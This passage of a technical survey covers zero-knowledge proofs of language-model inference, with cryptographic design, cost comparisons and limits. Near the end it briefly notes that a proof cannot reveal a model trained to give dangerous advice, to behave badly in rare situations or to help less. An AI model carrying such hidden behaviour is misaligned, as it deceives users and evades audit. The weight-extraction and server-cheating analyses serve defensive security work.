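This kind of guessing also works on parts of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about a trained language model to an auditor, has a separate commitment for each row of a weight matrix. Quantized weights take few different values, so an auditor who suspected a particular row could recompute its commitment and confirm the guess. To prevent this, the prover adds randomness. With elliptic curves, a row (w₁, w₂) can have the commitment

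w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + ρH,

where G₁, G₂ and H are public curve points and ρ is a secret random number. Every possible row fits this commitment for some ρ, so even unlimited computing power can't identify the right one.

The verifier can still combine such commitments, using public coefficients, into a commitment to the same combination of the rows. The blinding numbers combine in the same way. In *zkLLMPoT*, the prover uses a protocol called an inner-product argument to show that the combined row gives the claimed value, without ever sending the row.

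The scheme hides the weights perfectly, but it is binding only as long as the underlying mathematical problem is hard. A future quantum computer could therefore help a provider forge proofs, but it couldn't extract the weights from old commitments.

Clients of an open model can recompute *Sable*'s C_W from the published weights. A hiding commitment has the disadvantage that they could recompute it only if the provider also published its random numbers.

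### How 19,000 proofs reveal a model

*Sable* also leaks weights through its openings. The provider encodes the weights once, and every proof opens new random positions of the same encoding. A full column has 2²³ weights, which become 2²⁴ encoded values. The Merkle tree stores these in 2²² groups of four, and each proof opens 153 groups. Any 2²³ encoded values determine the column's polynomial, and therefore all its weights, so an attacker needs half of the groups.

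A single random opening misses a given group with probability 1 − 1/2²². After T proofs, the expected share of groups the attacker has seen is

1 − (1 − 1/2²²)^(153T) ≈ 1 − e^(−153T/2²²).

Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000.

If no group were opened twice, about 13,700 proofs would be enough. A column half as long would need half as many proofs. Each proof opens the same number of groups in every column, so the attacker recovers all the full-length columns at about the same time. Solving for the weights then takes only linear algebra. At 92.5 seconds per proof, a single GPU would produce the necessary proofs in about 20 days. Clients could pool their proofs, so limiting requests per customer wouldn't reliably prevent the attack.

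The attack might need fewer proofs, since an encoded value has about 31 bits and a weight has only eight. In principle, about a quarter as many encoded values as weights could determine the column, although computing the weights from so few values might be infeasible.

### Renewing a hiding commitment

Solberg gives the limit on FlashProve's hiding commitment as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. This matches the rough figure given earlier.

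Such a limit arises when the provider masks the encoding with a fixed supply of random numbers. In the small example, the provider could add one random term, ρX⁴. The encoded values at 33 and 22 would then be 68 − ρ and 82 + ρ. Opening one of them reveals nothing, because ρ could be anything, but an attacker who sees both can add them to cancel ρ and learn that f(33) + f(22) = 150. With k random terms, any k positions are safe to open, and further ones reveal equations about the weights. FlashProve's limit probably reflects a fixed supply of this kind, with each batch using up part of it. Adding more random numbers would raise the limit but make the encoding longer.

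The limit hardly matters for a single GPU, which at 110 tokens per second would take almost five years to prove 16.5 million requests of 1,024 tokens. A thousand GPUs sharing one commitment would reach the limit in less than two days, and the provider would then need another 39 minutes of GPU time to compute a new commitment.

Renewing the commitment could also let a provider change the model unnoticed, because the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one. The provider could rule this out by proving that both commitments open to the same value at a random point chosen after it published them. Two different sets of weights would almost certainly give different values there.

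Song avoids the limit by moving the openings inside the proof. The prover in FlashProve-Next uses fresh randomness each time to show that it knows encoded values with valid hash paths, without revealing the values to the verifier. Nothing accumulates from one proof to the next, so the provider can use the commitment indefinitely. The argument is incomplete because Song still has to construct the simulator that would establish zero knowledge for the newer version of the prover.

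### Masking the sumcheck

A hiding commitment alone doesn't keep the weights secret, because the sumcheck messages also depend on them. In the first sumcheck example, the prover sent 7X + 1, which reveals that the first two table entries add up to 1 and the last two to 8.

The prover can hide this by adding a random polynomial. Suppose it picks

p(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 20x₁ + 31x₂,

commits to it and states its sum over the four 0/1 points, which is 122, or 25 modulo 97. The verifier then draws a random number, say 3, and both parties run the sumcheck on g + 3p. The new total is 9 + 3 · 25 = 84, and the first message is 30X + 27 instead of 7X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 27 and 57, which add up to 84, so the check works as before. But the slope of 30 depends on the random coefficient 20, so it reveals nothing about the table.

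This doesn't make cheating easier. The prover fixes p and its claimed sum before it learns the multiplier 3, so an error in p's sum can cancel an error in g's sum for at most one multiplier.

At the end, the verifier must check that g(4, 10) + 3p(4, 10) = 62. If the prover opens p(4, 10) = 7, the verifier can compute g(4, 10) = 41. To hide this value too, the prover adds a random multiple of x₁(1 − x₁) to g before the protocol starts. The polynomial x₁(1 − x₁) is zero at every 0/1 point, so the table and its sum stay the same. At x₁ = 4 it is −12, so adding a random multiple of it makes g(4, 10) random.

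The masks are small. For a sumcheck with 30 variables and degree 3, a masking polynomial of this kind has only 91 coefficients, while the table has a billion entries. Masking a hash-based proof therefore needn't add much work. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal gives a prover overhead of about 3% for VEIL, a compiler from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to such proof systems. The theory takes thirty pages of new arguments, and Dalal used Claude to formalise the main theorems in Lean.

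*Sable* has no masking yet. Solberg would also have to add random values to every column, mix a random salt into each hashed group, and combine the totals of the lookup arguments so that they reveal less. These techniques are standard, but combining them with a prover that processes the model layer by layer needs its own security analysis.

### One commitment for many proofs

Every *Sable* proof opens the same weight commitment, and the work this takes depends on the size of the model rather than the length of the prompt. Xia and colleagues measured this for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a fixed model. Opening the fixed weights took nearly the same time for inputs from 64 to 2,048 tokens, so the time per token fell as inputs got longer.

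Plonk-style systems such as halo2 need an extra step because they normally commit to the whole witness afresh in every proof, so two proofs with the same weights don't share a weight commitment. It would take far too much work to hash the weights inside the circuit and compare the result with a published hash. In *Sable*'s circuit for the hash function BLAKE3, hashing 64 bytes takes 5,344 committed values, or about 84 per 8-bit weight. For 32 billion weights that is about 2.7 × 10¹² values, more than four times as many as *Sable* commits to for its longest sequence.

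A commit-and-prove system compares polynomials instead. It treats the weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on as coefficients and draws a random β after the prover has fixed both the published commitment and the weights in the circuit. The circuit computes

w₀ + w₁β + w₂β² + …,

which takes about one multiplication per weight, and the prover shows that the published commitment has the same value at β. If even one weight differs, the two values will almost certainly differ in a large field. A random mask keeps the value itself from revealing anything about the weights. Artemis is a commit-and-prove system designed for machine learning. It works with any polynomial commitment whose commitments can be added together, including schemes without a trusted setup.

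### Proving that the verifier would accept

A 135 MiB proof is acceptable for an auditor but too large to send with every reply. Recursion can shrink it. The verifier is a program, so the prover can produce a second proof that this program would accept the first proof. The large proof becomes part of the second proof's witness, and the client receives only the second proof. The verifier does much less work than the model, so the second proof covers a much smaller computation, and the prover can repeat the step to shrink the proof further.

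For 4,096 tokens, *Sable*'s verifier runs BLAKE3's basic step, which processes 64 bytes, about 4.2 million times. Solberg reduced this number from 17.8 million, partly by packing the data into fewer columns. The verifier also does 11 million multiplications in the extension field. BLAKE3 is awkward to prove because it works on 32-bit words, which don't fit into a 31-bit field, so the circuit splits each word into four bytes and looks up the bitwise operations in tables. At the measured speed, proving all the BLAKE3 steps would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time for the main proof. Solberg estimates that the whole first layer of recursion would take about 10%. A hash function designed for finite fields would reduce this work several-fold, but the proof would then rely on a further security assumption.

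Only the BLAKE3 circuit of the recursion exists so far. Solberg still has to build circuits for extension-field arithmetic, a program that turns a run of the verifier into a witness, and the outer layers that would produce the short final proof. For the last layer, Solberg plans an encoding with more redundancy. *Sable*'s current encoding is twice as long as the data, and each query contributes about half a bit of security. If the encoding were 16 times as long as the data, each query would contribute almost two bits, and the proof would need only about a quarter as many queries.

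Recursion would also help keep the weights secret. The client never sees the inner proofs, so only the outermost one has to be zero-knowledge. The opened positions would stay in the witness, so 19,000 proofs would no longer reveal the model. The provider would still have to replace C_W with a hiding commitment, because anyone can test a guess about the weights against the current one.

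## Proving whole language models: time, size and cost

In 2024, a GPU took about 13 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight language model. By late 2026, a newer GPU could prove one pass of a 32-billion-weight model on twice as much text in a minute and a half. These systems combine methods from the previous sections, and their timings show which steps still take the most work.

### The first language model provers

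zkLLM, the system whose attention protocol splits exponents into digits, needed 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove LLaMA-2-13B on 2,048 tokens. The proof hides the weights and is shorter than 200 kilobytes. For the version with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388.3 seconds, a proof of 183 kilobytes and a verification time of 2.36 seconds.

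These times are hard to reproduce. Xia and colleagues ran a reworked public version of zkLLM on another A100 and measured 47.8 seconds for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes, four times as long as the 388 seconds. They also found that this version doesn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so the verifier still accepts the proof after someone changes them.

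zkGPT proves GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. The number of tokens was apparently 32, which Xia and colleagues inferred from the sizes of the matrices. The team behind *zkComposer* measured 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 cores, where ordinary inference took 94.55 milliseconds. The overhead on that machine is therefore about 1,560. Doubling the length can't explain a nearly sevenfold increase in proving time, so the setup must also have differed.

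DeepProve, a GKR-based system, covers a complete generated reply with one proof. On ordinary server processors, its developers report proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 with 270 million weights. They report that verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Xia and colleagues could compare a published DeepProve rate directly with their own independent measurement. For Gemma 3 at a length of 512 tokens, they measured 57.1 tokens per minute, while the developers report 64.

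That rate evidently leaves out part of the work. The complete run took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens per minute. The prover spent two thirds of that running the integer model to obtain the witness, a step DeepProve times separately. On an A100, the step took at most a fifth of the total time, but a run of 1,024 tokens still took 1,278 seconds. Xia and colleagues couldn't get DeepProve to prove a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration they tried.

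VerInf used a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, but took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report. That is about 51 seconds per token.

### Large models on a single GPU

Three systems from 2026 prove models with more than 30 billion weights at tens of tokens per second on one GPU. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second. The lower figure is for Gemma 4 31B on an H100, serving one request at a time, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. Attestable hasn't published its code, and noze notes that the announcement doesn't name the proof system, the field or the number of queries, so outsiders can't check the claimed 100 bits of security. The prover handles up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of Gemma's limit.

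*Sable*'s code and measurements are public. In the main test, Solberg used sequences of 4,096 tokens, with the last 16 generated by the model. Proving Qwen2.5-32B's inference on one sequence took 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a data-centre GPU with 96 GB of memory. The time hardly depends on the text. A passage from Wikipedia took 92.3 seconds and a prompt of random tokens took 92.5. These times exclude a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes on each new machine.

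The verifier takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. The compiled part, which does most of the arithmetic, takes only 1.3 seconds, and much of the rest is overhead from the surrounding Python program. Solberg estimates that a fully compiled verifier would take a few seconds.

At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one such proof costs 6.4 cents. Putting four sequences into one proof lowers the cost to 4.4 cents per sequence, because they share the work on the weights. Proving a single sequence of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

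FlashProve proves the largest model of the three. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It takes a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick and turns it into an integer model with lookup tables for the non-linear steps. The provider commits to the weights once, in the 39-minute preparation described earlier.

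The prover then works on batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each. It moves the weights onto the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time, so a model with 400 billion weights can run on a card with 80 GB of memory. The host computer needs another 260 to 290 GB.

The cryptographic part is an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover's messages are long tables and the verifier reads only a few random positions in each. FlashProve commits to the tables with the Reed-Solomon codes and Merkle trees described earlier, and its test of the encoding reveals nothing about the data. The developers proved the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge in Lean. They have tested the GPU programs but have not proved them correct.

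A batch takes 223 seconds on an H100, or about 110 tokens per second. This rate counts all tokens in the windows, most of which are input. Each client has to wait for the whole batch. Merbaum and colleagues give a time of 58.8 seconds for a single window. If the time grows linearly with the number of windows, this works out to about 52 seconds of fixed work per batch plus 7 seconds per window. Loading the weights and opening their commitment probably account for much of the fixed work.

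Each request gets its own proof of about 18.8 MB. Checking the proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads.

Enter.co reports that Anthropic credits its own model, Claude, with FlashProve's improvements, which came from applying known cryptographic tools in new ways. Ticong reports that FlashProve is described as unmaintained in its repository and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

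| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Proof size | Verification | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7B model) | yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 32 (inferred) | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | yes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 512 | 24-core CPU | 64 tokens/min | 17 MB | 3.8 s | yes |
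| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | – | 14.3 h | – | – | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | up to 16,000 | H100 | 53 tokens/s | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – | can't be checked |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 18.8 s | no |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 239 MiB | 26.8 s | no |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40.2 s | no |
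| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s | yes |

A dash means the figure is missing from the sources used here. DeepProve's proof size and verification time come from the run by Xia and colleagues.

### Why the rows are not like for like

Dividing proving time by the number of weights and tokens adjusts for differences in model size and token count. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds per weight per token, while *Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. This is 40 to 64 times less, although Solberg points out that *Sable*'s newer GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100. zkGPT and DeepProve take thousands of picoseconds, partly because they run on CPUs.

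For a mixture-of-experts model, the time per weight depends on which weights we count. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds per weight if we count only the 16 billion weights that each token uses, and about 0.02 if we count all 400 billion. *Sable* takes 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds per active weight on Qwen3-30B-A3B, far more than on a dense model, partly because the prover still has to open the commitment to the inactive experts.

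Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its share of the work grows with context length. FlashProve's 1,024-token windows keep that share small, but it is about half in *Sable*'s longest sequence.

A *Sable* proof covers the whole reply, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token. A provider would need 500 windows, or about 77 minutes of GPU time, to check a 500-token reply this way. Under FlashProve's looser policy, one proof can check every token of a reply, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed. This makes sense because the prover has to process the whole window either way.

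Another difference is that *Sable* does not provide zero knowledge, while the times for FlashProve and zkLLM include it. Adding zero knowledge to *Sable* would require masks and a hiding commitment, and no one has measured how much time these would add to its prover.

### Two baselines for the overhead

*Sable* reports an overhead of 41 to 50 on Qwen2.5-32B, and *FlashProve* reports 72 to 94. These ratios have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

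Solberg measures overhead against the time *Sable*'s own serving program takes for the same job on the same GPU. For the 4,096-token sequence, that program takes 1.86 seconds to read the prompt and generate 16 tokens, so the overhead is 92.5/1.86, or about 50 times. A standard FP8 serving program takes about 1.06 seconds, which raises the overhead to about 90 times.

FlashProve's baseline is prompt processing alone, with the model running in FP8 under vLLM on eight H100s. The prover uses one GPU, so the overhead is per GPU. Comparing it with all eight would make the overhead eight times as high. The overhead of 94 comes from the heaviest load tested, where vLLM uses its GPUs most efficiently. The prover handles 110 tokens per second, so the two overheads correspond to baseline speeds of roughly 8,000 and 10,000 prompt tokens per second per GPU.

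*Sable*'s overhead, calculated in a similar way, would be about 200, because the FP8 program processes the 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds. FlashProve's overhead is lower by this measure, but it was measured on a different GPU and with a mixture-of-experts model.

The choice matters so much because generating a token takes far longer than reading one. In Solberg's test, the FP8 program read 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, then took about 0.6 seconds to generate 15 more. The prover does about the same work per token in both cases, so the overhead looks smaller when the reply is long.

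For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512, *Sable*'s serving program takes about 20 seconds when it handles the request alone. If proving time grows in proportion to length, the proof takes about 104 seconds, an overhead of about 5 times. But a provider normally serves many requests at once. With 32 at once, each uses 2.4 seconds of GPU time, so the overhead rises to about 43 times.

A slow serving program also lowers the overhead ratio. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, *Sable*'s overhead for 4,096 tokens is only 17, because its serving program handles experts inefficiently and takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token. The overhead for the prompt alone is 41. Proving time in GPU-seconds is therefore a better guide to a provider's costs than the overhead.

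### Where the time goes

*Sable* spends about two thirds of its time on sumchecks and lookups and the rest on committing to values and opening them. For one layer and 4,096 tokens, the first pass, which computes and commits to the witness, takes 0.26 seconds, the proving pass takes 1.01 seconds, and the final opening takes 0.30 seconds. The proportions are almost the same at 16,384 tokens.

The matrix products are a small part of the prover's work, as expected from the product sumcheck. Most of the work comes from rounding, activations and softmax. For 4,096 tokens the prover makes 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups, or about 26 million per token.

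Part of this work, computing attention scores, grows with the square of the sequence length. Four sequences of 4,096 tokens need 4.31 × 10¹¹ lookups, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens needs 7.20 × 10¹¹. The total number of tokens is the same, so the difference comes from attention. This implies that attention scores account for about 22% of the lookups at 4,096 tokens and 54% at 16,384. At 65,536 tokens they would account for 82%, and the prover would need ten times as many lookups as at 16,384.

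The work on the weights doesn't grow with the length, so proving four sequences together takes only 2.74 times as long as proving one. By a linear estimate, the fixed part is about 39 of the 92.5 seconds for one sequence, though the GPU is partly idle for some of that time because the job is small. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fixed part is about 52 of 84.7 seconds.

Other provers have different bottlenecks. Xia and colleagues timed six of them and found no step that dominated in all of them. In ZKTorch, commitments took 56% of the time. In Expander, on a single transformer block, sumchecks took 80 to 85% of the time, while commitments and openings together took at most 5.5%.

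Within one system, each step's share of the time can also change with the number of tokens. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the largest share at 1,024 tokens, 36%. At 2,048 tokens, that share fell to 26%, and the share for computing the witness rose to 44%. In the fine-tuning test by Xia and colleagues, which used a 7-billion-weight model, opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds at 2,048, while opening the weights took 11.5 seconds regardless of the number of tokens.

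The type of commitment affected proof size more than proving time. On the Expander block, switching from elliptic-curve to hash-based commitments made the proof about seven times as large and cut proving time by a third. The switch also changed the field, so the speedup can't all be attributed to the hashes.

### Memory and parallel proving

Running out of memory can make a proof impossible, whereas moving data usually takes little time. In measurements by Xia and colleagues, transfers took at most 8% of the proving time. But one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model needed more memory than a 40 GB card has. It finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. DeepProve used 60 GB of main memory at 64 tokens and 260 GB at 1,024.

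*Sable* saves memory by recomputing each layer's witness instead of storing it, which takes about 42 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens. This reduces GPU memory use to 37 GiB, or 72 GiB for 16,384 tokens. A sequence of 32,768 tokens still doesn't fit on the 96 GB card, and neither do eight sequences of 4,096.

*zkComposer* found that zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 threads because the threads wait for data from main memory. Its memory use rose from 240.5 GB at 64 tokens to 532.4 GB at 256 tokens.

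*zkComposer* splits one large proof into several smaller ones. In GKR, each layer's sumcheck needs a random point from the previous sumcheck, so the prover has to work through the layers in order. Suppose the network has twelve layers and the prover splits it after the sixth. It runs the whole network, commits to the values that pass from layer 6 to layer 7, and then can prove the two halves in parallel. Both proofs use the same commitment, so the output of the first half must equal the input of the second.

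The prover keeps the intermediate values secret by masking the extra commitments with enough randomness for every opening the architecture requires. The token sequence can be split in a similar way.

With twelve parts, GPT-2 proofs were 2.87 times faster than zkGPT's on 16 cores and 4.83 times faster on 192. The gain on 16 cores shows that smaller proofs also use the same hardware more efficiently. Splitting the token sequence as well raised the largest speedup to 6.84 times. Proving the parts one after another reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. A provider can't get the largest speedup and the largest memory saving at once, because the speedup requires proving the parts in parallel.

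Even with a 6.84-fold speedup, proving GPT-2 in the 64-token example would take over 200 times as long as running it. Splitting makes better use of a machine, but the prover still has to do essentially all the sumchecks and lookups.

### What faster hardware can and cannot do

Chip designers have mostly worked on the operations that older proof systems need. Nine of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed focus on weighted sums of curve points or finite-field Fourier transforms. None of the twenty is built around lookups, and only three were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional.

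Speeding up one step saves at most the time that step took. Chimera, a prover that combines a GPU with a CPU, made sumchecks about eight times faster but whole proofs only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Those figures imply that sumchecks had taken a quarter to a little under half of the time. Commitments then became the main bottleneck. A design for reconfigurable chips made a hash-based commitment up to 264 times faster than software, but a complete proof only 3.85 times faster.

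The steps also have different hardware bottlenecks. On the A100, memory bandwidth limited Reed-Solomon encoding, so faster memory would speed it up. Simple sumchecks were limited by how many integer instructions the chip can start per second. In the basic form of LogUp, threads had to wait for one another while computing the divisions. *Sable* avoids these divisions by using GKR to add the fractions, and its large GKR rounds run at 83 to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

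AI chips also have units for multiplying matrices of small numbers, which most provers don't use. TensorZKP builds field arithmetic from these products and reports a 36-fold speedup over a prover that uses only the GPU's ordinary units. Google's TPUs can do similar work. Providers already own this hardware, whereas a chip designed for proving could be obsolete before it is finished if proof systems keep changing this quickly.

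More arithmetic units won't speed up steps that must run in sequence. A *Sable* proof for 4,096 tokens contains about half a million random challenges, and the prover must hash the preceding message before it can compute each one. Each layer has about 3,800 small sumcheck rounds of 12 to 18 microseconds, mostly spent on this hashing. Over 64 layers, that adds up to 3 or 4 seconds. Reducing this time further requires faster hashing, fewer rounds, or splitting the proof into independent parts, as *zkComposer* does.

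Better software could still make the prover somewhat faster on the same GPU. Before building *Sable*, Solberg estimated its proving time from the protocol's operation counts and typical hardware rates. The estimates were 37.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens and 254 seconds for 16,384, compared with measured times of 92.5 and 398 seconds. If the prover reached these estimates, its overhead relative to *Sable*'s own serving program would be about 20 times for the shorter length and 26 times for the longer one. The estimates may be off by a factor of two, but they suggest that better programming alone won't make the overhead negligible.

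Reducing proving time much further on the same hardware requires fewer operations. Protocol changes could achieve this by having the prover commit to fewer intermediate values, make fewer lookups per attention score, or open the weights of unused experts with less computation. Constraint fusion in zkGPT is one such change. Changing the model can also help, for instance by using a form of attention that computes fewer scores, but the provider then has to serve that model.

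No useful lower bound on the overhead seems to be known. Inference and proof together can't take less time than inference alone, because the prover has to obtain the reply, but this doesn't rule out a proof that adds very little time. SafetyNets had only 5% overhead for a network with public weights and only polynomial operations. No comparable result exists for a standard transformer with secret weights.

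Failed attempts to speed up a prover don't establish a minimum proving time either. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that each seemed likely to help, including a better method for adding curve points and fewer transfers to disk. Some made the prover faster and others made it slower, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The researchers explicitly draw no conclusion from this about how fast better software or hardware could make the proofs.

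## What an accepted proof establishes

When a verifier program accepts a proof, it has checked a mathematical relation between a commitment, a prompt and a reply. The client wants to conclude that a particular model gave this answer. That takes six premises:

1. The commitment is to the model the client means.
2. The statement covers the whole prompt and the whole reply.
3. The server did not choose the sampling seed.
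4. The integer model is the one the server uses.
5. The protocol is sound.
6. The code implements the protocol.

Cryptography alone doesn't settle all of these. For some, the client depends on whoever published the commitment, on its own software, or on people who have read the code.

### Where the commitment comes from

C_W is a number, and the client cannot tell from it alone which model it represents or who developed that model. If the client gets C_W from the server, the server can commit to a cheap model, advertise an expensive one and still give a valid proof for every reply. Ticong therefore advises FlashProve users to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

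Who can vouch for a model's commitment depends on whom the client suspects. If the client suspects a reseller, a commitment published by the developer is enough. If the model is open, anyone can recompute the commitment. If the model is closed and the client suspects the developer, an outside evaluator can test the model and demand a proof for every answer. The commitment then identifies the model that achieved those results, whatever the developer calls it. The evaluator should receive the commitment before revealing any test questions, so that the developer can't prepare a special model for the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit must later show customers that it still uses that model.

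### How much of the exchange the statement covers

Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and a FlashProve proof checks only the last one, as under the default policy. The proof shows that this token is the committed model's most likely continuation of the text before it, but any other model could have produced the first 199 tokens. FlashProve's optional policy checks all 200 tokens, but less strictly.

*Sable* checks every token exactly and also checks that the reply ends in the right place. The reply must end with a stop token or at the length limit, and no earlier token may be a stop token. If the limit is 512 tokens and the server delivers only the first 120 of the 200 tokens, *Sable*'s verifier rejects the proof. FlashProve's verifier, as Solberg points out, accepts a truncated reply as a complete one.

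| | *Sable* | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply tokens checked per proof | all | one | all |
| Condition for each token | the integer model's exact choice | the integer model's most likely token | within limits the user sets |
| Checks random sampling | yes | no | no |
| Checks where the reply ends | yes | no | no |

A hidden system prompt changes the statement being proved. If a client asks which of two products is better, and the server first inserts an instruction to recommend product B, the model may correctly compute a biased answer. In *Sable*, the client checks the proof against the full text it knows, so a proof for text with a hidden beginning fails. With FlashProve-Next, the client learns that the provider used the hidden prompt it had committed to, but not whether that prompt favours product B.

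Text can also enter a conversation later, for example from a web search. Solberg counts such text as part of the prompt only if the client can check where it came from. Song explicitly leaves out the truth of tool outputs. The first version also leaves out content from other models, such as reasoning summaries or verdicts from external safety classifiers. An AI agent may combine dozens of model calls with searches and programs, and a proof for one call doesn't cover the rest.

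### Seeds and refusals

A server that could try 20 seeds would have an 88% chance of getting a reply that the model gives one time in ten. *Sable*'s seed therefore depends on the client's random number, and FlashProve's default policy accepts only the most likely token. In FlashProve-Next, the client and the server each contribute a number, but Song doesn't claim that this protects against a server that tries many values for its own number.

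Sometimes the client has a reason to cheat. Anthropic suggests that a company could use a proof to show others that a particular model had carried out a security analysis. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* adds the example of a model approving a business plan. In *Sable*, the company would be the client and would supply the random number. It could repeat the request until the model found no problems and publish only the proof of that run. The people it wants to convince should therefore choose the number themselves or insist on deterministic decoding. They should also read the prompt, because the company could have rephrased its question until it liked the answer.

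If a seed leads to an unwanted reply, the server can also refuse to answer by reporting a fault and waiting for the client to try again with a new random number. To get the one-in-ten reply this way, it would have to refuse nine times on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals per prompt, or send random numbers only under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, a new number doesn't change the reply, so the server can harmlessly reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt.

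An honest server sometimes fails to produce a proof, because the integer model has no defined output for a few inputs. Song objects that these failures can leak information about a closed model. They depend on hidden intermediate values, so someone who sends enough prompts can learn about those values from the pattern of failures. Song's target for FlashProve-Next is at most about one failure per million responses from an honest server, even if the prompts are designed to cause failures.

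### The integer model and the model the client expects

A provider that serves the integer model avoids the mismatch with floating-point replies. Even then, the proof doesn't show how the server first produced the text. The server could draft a reply with a small model and prove it afterwards, provided the committed model would have given exactly the same reply. The client loses nothing, and the server saves no computing because it still has to run the committed model to obtain the witness. Song therefore describes the claim as being about possessing a valid record of the computation, not about which GPU did the work.

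The client may still be thinking of the floating-point original rather than the integer version that was proved. Developers' published test scores usually come from the original, so they don't automatically apply to the integer version. Solberg says a provider has to report the integer model's accuracy separately, and notes that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks. The versions can also differ in ways that a benchmark wouldn't show. For example, when *Sable* samples randomly, it never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one.

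### The soundness of the protocol

*Sable*'s soundness theorem assumes an idealised hash function and committed weights that are all within their permitted range. *Sable* does not prove that the weights are in range. For a closed model, proving this would take one lookup per weight, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ for the 32-billion-weight model, which is less than 5% of the lookups in *Sable*'s longest proof.

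One step of the security analysis has weaker support than the others. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers *Sable*'s exact way of opening its commitments, which brings in shorter columns partway through the folding and commits only to every second fold. The analysis instead combines existing theorems round by round to bound the error from this step below 2⁻¹⁵⁹. This is far less than the overall error of 2⁻¹⁰³, which leaves room for a somewhat worse bound but does not protect against a mistake in the argument itself.

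Researchers have found weaknesses in some instantiations of Fiat-Shamir. They have also found weaknesses in what a weight commitment alone guarantees, as in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026). A client therefore needs to know which version of a protocol a security proof covers, and under which assumptions.

### What Lean covers and what it leaves to testing

The Lean proofs of FlashProve's security properties make a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but they still depend on assumptions. According to Help Net Security, Lean also guarantees that the slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

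The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee. It agreed with the reference verifier in tests, but it might still accept a malformed proof that the reference verifier would reject. A client could use the fast verifier for routine checks and the slower reference verifier for important replies.

The developers applied no formal tools to the prover. This matters less to the client than to the provider, because a correct verifier rejects false proofs whatever program produced them. But zero knowledge depends on the prover's random masks, so a prover with a faulty random number generator could leak information about the provider's weights while its proofs still passed every check.

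Lean also can't check whether a theorem is the one the client needs. FlashProve's soundness theorem has no stopping rule, so it can be correct even though a shortened reply passes. People have to read the formal statements to notice such omissions, and FlashProve includes an interactive visualiser to help them. *VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues) provides an audit document for the same purpose, and warns that nothing formally guarantees that the Lean statements match the paper or any implementation.

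Song labels each technical claim by its evidence, which may be a written proof, a Lean theorem, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question. This makes it easier to see which parts of FlashProve-Next still depend on testing. *Sable* has no machine-checked proof, so its users depend on Solberg's written proofs and on tests, including some that try forged values. Engineers have begun to translate cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean to prove that the running code matches its specification.

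### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

An accepted proof shows that a model computed its reply correctly, not that the reply is true. *Sable*'s version of Qwen2.5-32B got about 158 of the GSM8K problems wrong, and an honest server could produce an accepted proof for each wrong answer.

An accepted proof also doesn't establish that a model is safe. If a developer trains a model to give dangerous advice or to behave badly in rare situations, that behaviour is part of the committed weights, and the proofs will verify. A proof could reveal that the developer had secretly switched to a weaker model, but not that it had trained the committed model to help less. Song likewise doesn't cover a model that shortens its own reasoning. Ticong notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a task need separate evaluation.

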